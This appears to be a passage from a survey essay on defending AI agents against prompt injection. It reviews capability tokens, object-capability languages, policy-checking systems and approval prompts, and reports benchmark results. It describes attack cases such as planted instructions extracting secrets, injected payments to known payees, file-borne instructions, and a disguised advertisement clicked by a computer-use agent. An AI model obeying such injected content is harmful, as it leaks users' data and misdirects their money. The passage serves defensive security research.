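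*Delegation Without Trust* sets stricter requirements. Tokens should be short-lived, work only for the program that received them, and lose authority each time one agent passes work to another. The model should have no part in authorisation decisions, because an attacker who hijacked it could then use it to grant access.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) compares two ways to narrow a token. With OAuth's token exchange, an agent asks a central server for a weaker one. With newer formats called Macaroons and Biscuits, the holder can add restrictions without contacting the issuer. The office assistant could take a token for the supplier's correspondence, restrict it to one email and the next ten minutes, and give that version to a subagent.

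An agent may not need to hold credentials. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes MiniScope, in which an intermediary keeps the credentials and carries out only the operations that the user's grant covers. The review also notes that in some systems a model may choose a token's scope. Cryptography can stop anyone from widening that scope later, but it can't correct a scope that was too wide from the start.

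Whether a narrow token is a capability depends on how the harness uses it. A token that identifies one invoice and grants the right to read it combines naming and authority, much like Close's web-keys. If the harness instead attaches a token for a whole mailbox to every call the model makes, the token works like a browser cookie. In either case, a short lifetime gives little protection against prompt injection, because the supplier's email reaches the model during the task, while the token is valid.

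### Object-capability languages for agents

The designs closest to Hardy's remedy have the model write programs in a language where code can use only the objects it has been given. Odersky and colleagues built one such design, TACIT, on Scala 3. Before a piece of code runs, the compiler checks which capabilities it could use and rejects it if they include any it wasn't given.

In the paper's main example, an agent has to compare confidential contracts and write a summary. Its environment contains objects for the contract database and a single output file. There is no object for the network, so the agent's code cannot refer to it. The contracts arrive in a sealed wrapper, and the agent can apply a function to the contents only if that function uses no capabilities, which means it cannot write, send or print anything. A separate trusted model without tools summarises the wrapped text, and the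 summary stays wrapped. The user can read the summary on screen, but the agent receives only a placeholder.

Odersky and colleagues tested this on a software project that contained secret keys. They ran 131 trials on each of two models, including both planted instructions and direct requests from users for the secrets. With the wrapper, neither model revealed a secret. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the secrets in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%, but MiniMax revealed them in 8 of the 11 trials where the user asked for them.

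Writing Scala did not make the agents noticeably worse at their work. On a customer service benchmark, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher than with ordinary tool calls, and on a coding benchmark MiniMax's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7%. On AgentDojo, TACIT stopped all but one of 1,926 attacks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it completed far more travel tasks than CaMeL, but with o4-mini it completed fewer tasks of every kind.

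*LACUNA* (2026) applies the same compiler checks to programs with gaps that a model fills in at run time. The objects available at a gap are the model's permissions there. This is a capability system in Hardy's sense, because code can use exactly the tools it can refer to. The contract example also qualifies. TACIT's general library qualifies only in part, since an agent opens a directory by giving its path and reaches the network through a list of permitted host names.

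Neither design keeps a fooled model from misusing an object it has been given. The office assistant's developer would therefore have to supply a narrow object, such as one that can only send replies to the supplier's known address.

### Misuse and false content within the limits

Even a narrow capability leaves room for misuse. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns a company's written policies into checks on tool calls. In its banking tests, the checks blocked payments to the attacker's account in all 240 cases where an agent attempted one. But in 2.8% of the banking cases with one model and 7.9% with another, the agent sent the injected payment to someone the user had paid before. Limiting the office assistant to known addresses has the same weakness.

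Shi and colleagues place such attacks outside Progent's scope. They give the example of a seller whose text persuades an agent to choose the seller's product from several valid options.

These designs also don't prevent a summary from omitting the supplier's price increase. CaMeL would mark the summary as untrusted, but the employee would still read it. Progent checks only tool calls, not text. Willison warned in 2023 that a quarantined model could talk users into pasting their own data into an attacker's website.

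Some of these cases may have no technical solution. In both successful attacks on RANDORI, the attacker replaced the contents of a text file, and the user then asked the agent to make a payment by following the file's instructions. CaMeL's threat model excludes this case. The agent did what its user asked, and stopping it would require refusing all such requests or judging whether the file looked suspicious.

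### Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads

CaMeL has particular trouble with open-ended requests. If the employee asks the assistant to do whatever the supplier's email requires, the privileged model has to write a plan without knowing what that is. In one of the banking tests, the user asked the agent to do what a file required, and the model wrote a loop that could call any tool named in the file. With the policy checks off, the file's author could then direct the agent as if CaMeL were not in use.

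Planning in advance seems even harder for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, since it normally looks at the screen before every click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) had the privileged model write a plan in advance, with branches for whatever might appear. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with 5 on AgentDojo, and about half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that never ran. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this approach kept 57% of the undefended agent's performance when success on any of five attempts counted, and 28% with a single attempt.

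Outsiders could still influence which branch the agent took. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it because its plan included a step for closing cookie notices. They had left out CaMeL's policy checks because a click at a given screen position has no fixed meaning that a policy could test.

Progent handles open-ended tasks more easily because its policy can grow, but each expansion depends on whoever approves it. Defences that barely reduce task completion on AgentDojo may also reduce it more elsewhere. The *Kairos* system, which enforces its checks outside the model, raised the share of tasks completed under attack on AgentDojo from 59.8% to 69.5%. On *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended tasks, the share fell from 55.5% to 37.1%.

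Foerster and colleagues reply that computer tasks are often more predictable than they appear, and that someone can inspect a complete plan before it runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, predicts that the loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. The difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini on travel tasks gives this some support. But better planning won't help when the information that determines the next step is only in the supplier's email.

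### Writing policies and approving exceptions

All of these designs need somebody to decide what the agent may do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) observes that strict enforcement is only as good as the policy it enforces, and that systems that translate ordinary language into rules usually rely on a model whose output nobody validates. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) cites one rule-writing system that produced only 71% of the necessary rules.

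NOMOS adds a program that examines the model's rules before they take effect. The share of consequential calls that broke the written policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in one test setting and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the other. Policies can also be too strict. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) reports that overly narrow rules in field testing made agents so much less useful that developers turned the protection off.

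When a policy doesn't cover a case, the system usually asks the user. Wang and colleagues note that a single coding task in Claude Code can produce dozens of such requests, and they compare these to browser security warnings, which users clicked through more than 90% of the time. An "always allow" button reduces the interruptions, but it widens the agent's authority, and products have no systematic way to narrow it again. The CaMeL paper acknowledges user fatigue. Progent's 6% is encouraging, but it counts policy updates on a benchmark, and a user who sees few requests may still not read them carefully.

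### Use in products

Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent products in April 2026. Sixteen let users set boundaries such as permitted directories, 15 asked for approval of individual actions, and 14 accepted written policies. None offered labels for trusted and untrusted data, although Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experiment the following month. Wang and colleagues take these numbers as evidence that human participation is essential. The numbers may also reflect what is easiest to add to an existing product, since an approval button needs no new architecture.

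Software enforces fewer policies than the count of written policies suggests. Many products accept policies as ordinary text, such as Claude Code's CLAUDE.md file, and rely on the model to follow them.

OpenAI uses the same check on outgoing information for links in ChatGPT, page visits and bookmarks in its Atlas browser, and searches in its Deep Research tool. Small applications that ChatGPT builds run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that detects unexpected communication and asks the user for consent. These controls restrict only outside communication, so the agent can still access private data and read untrusted content.
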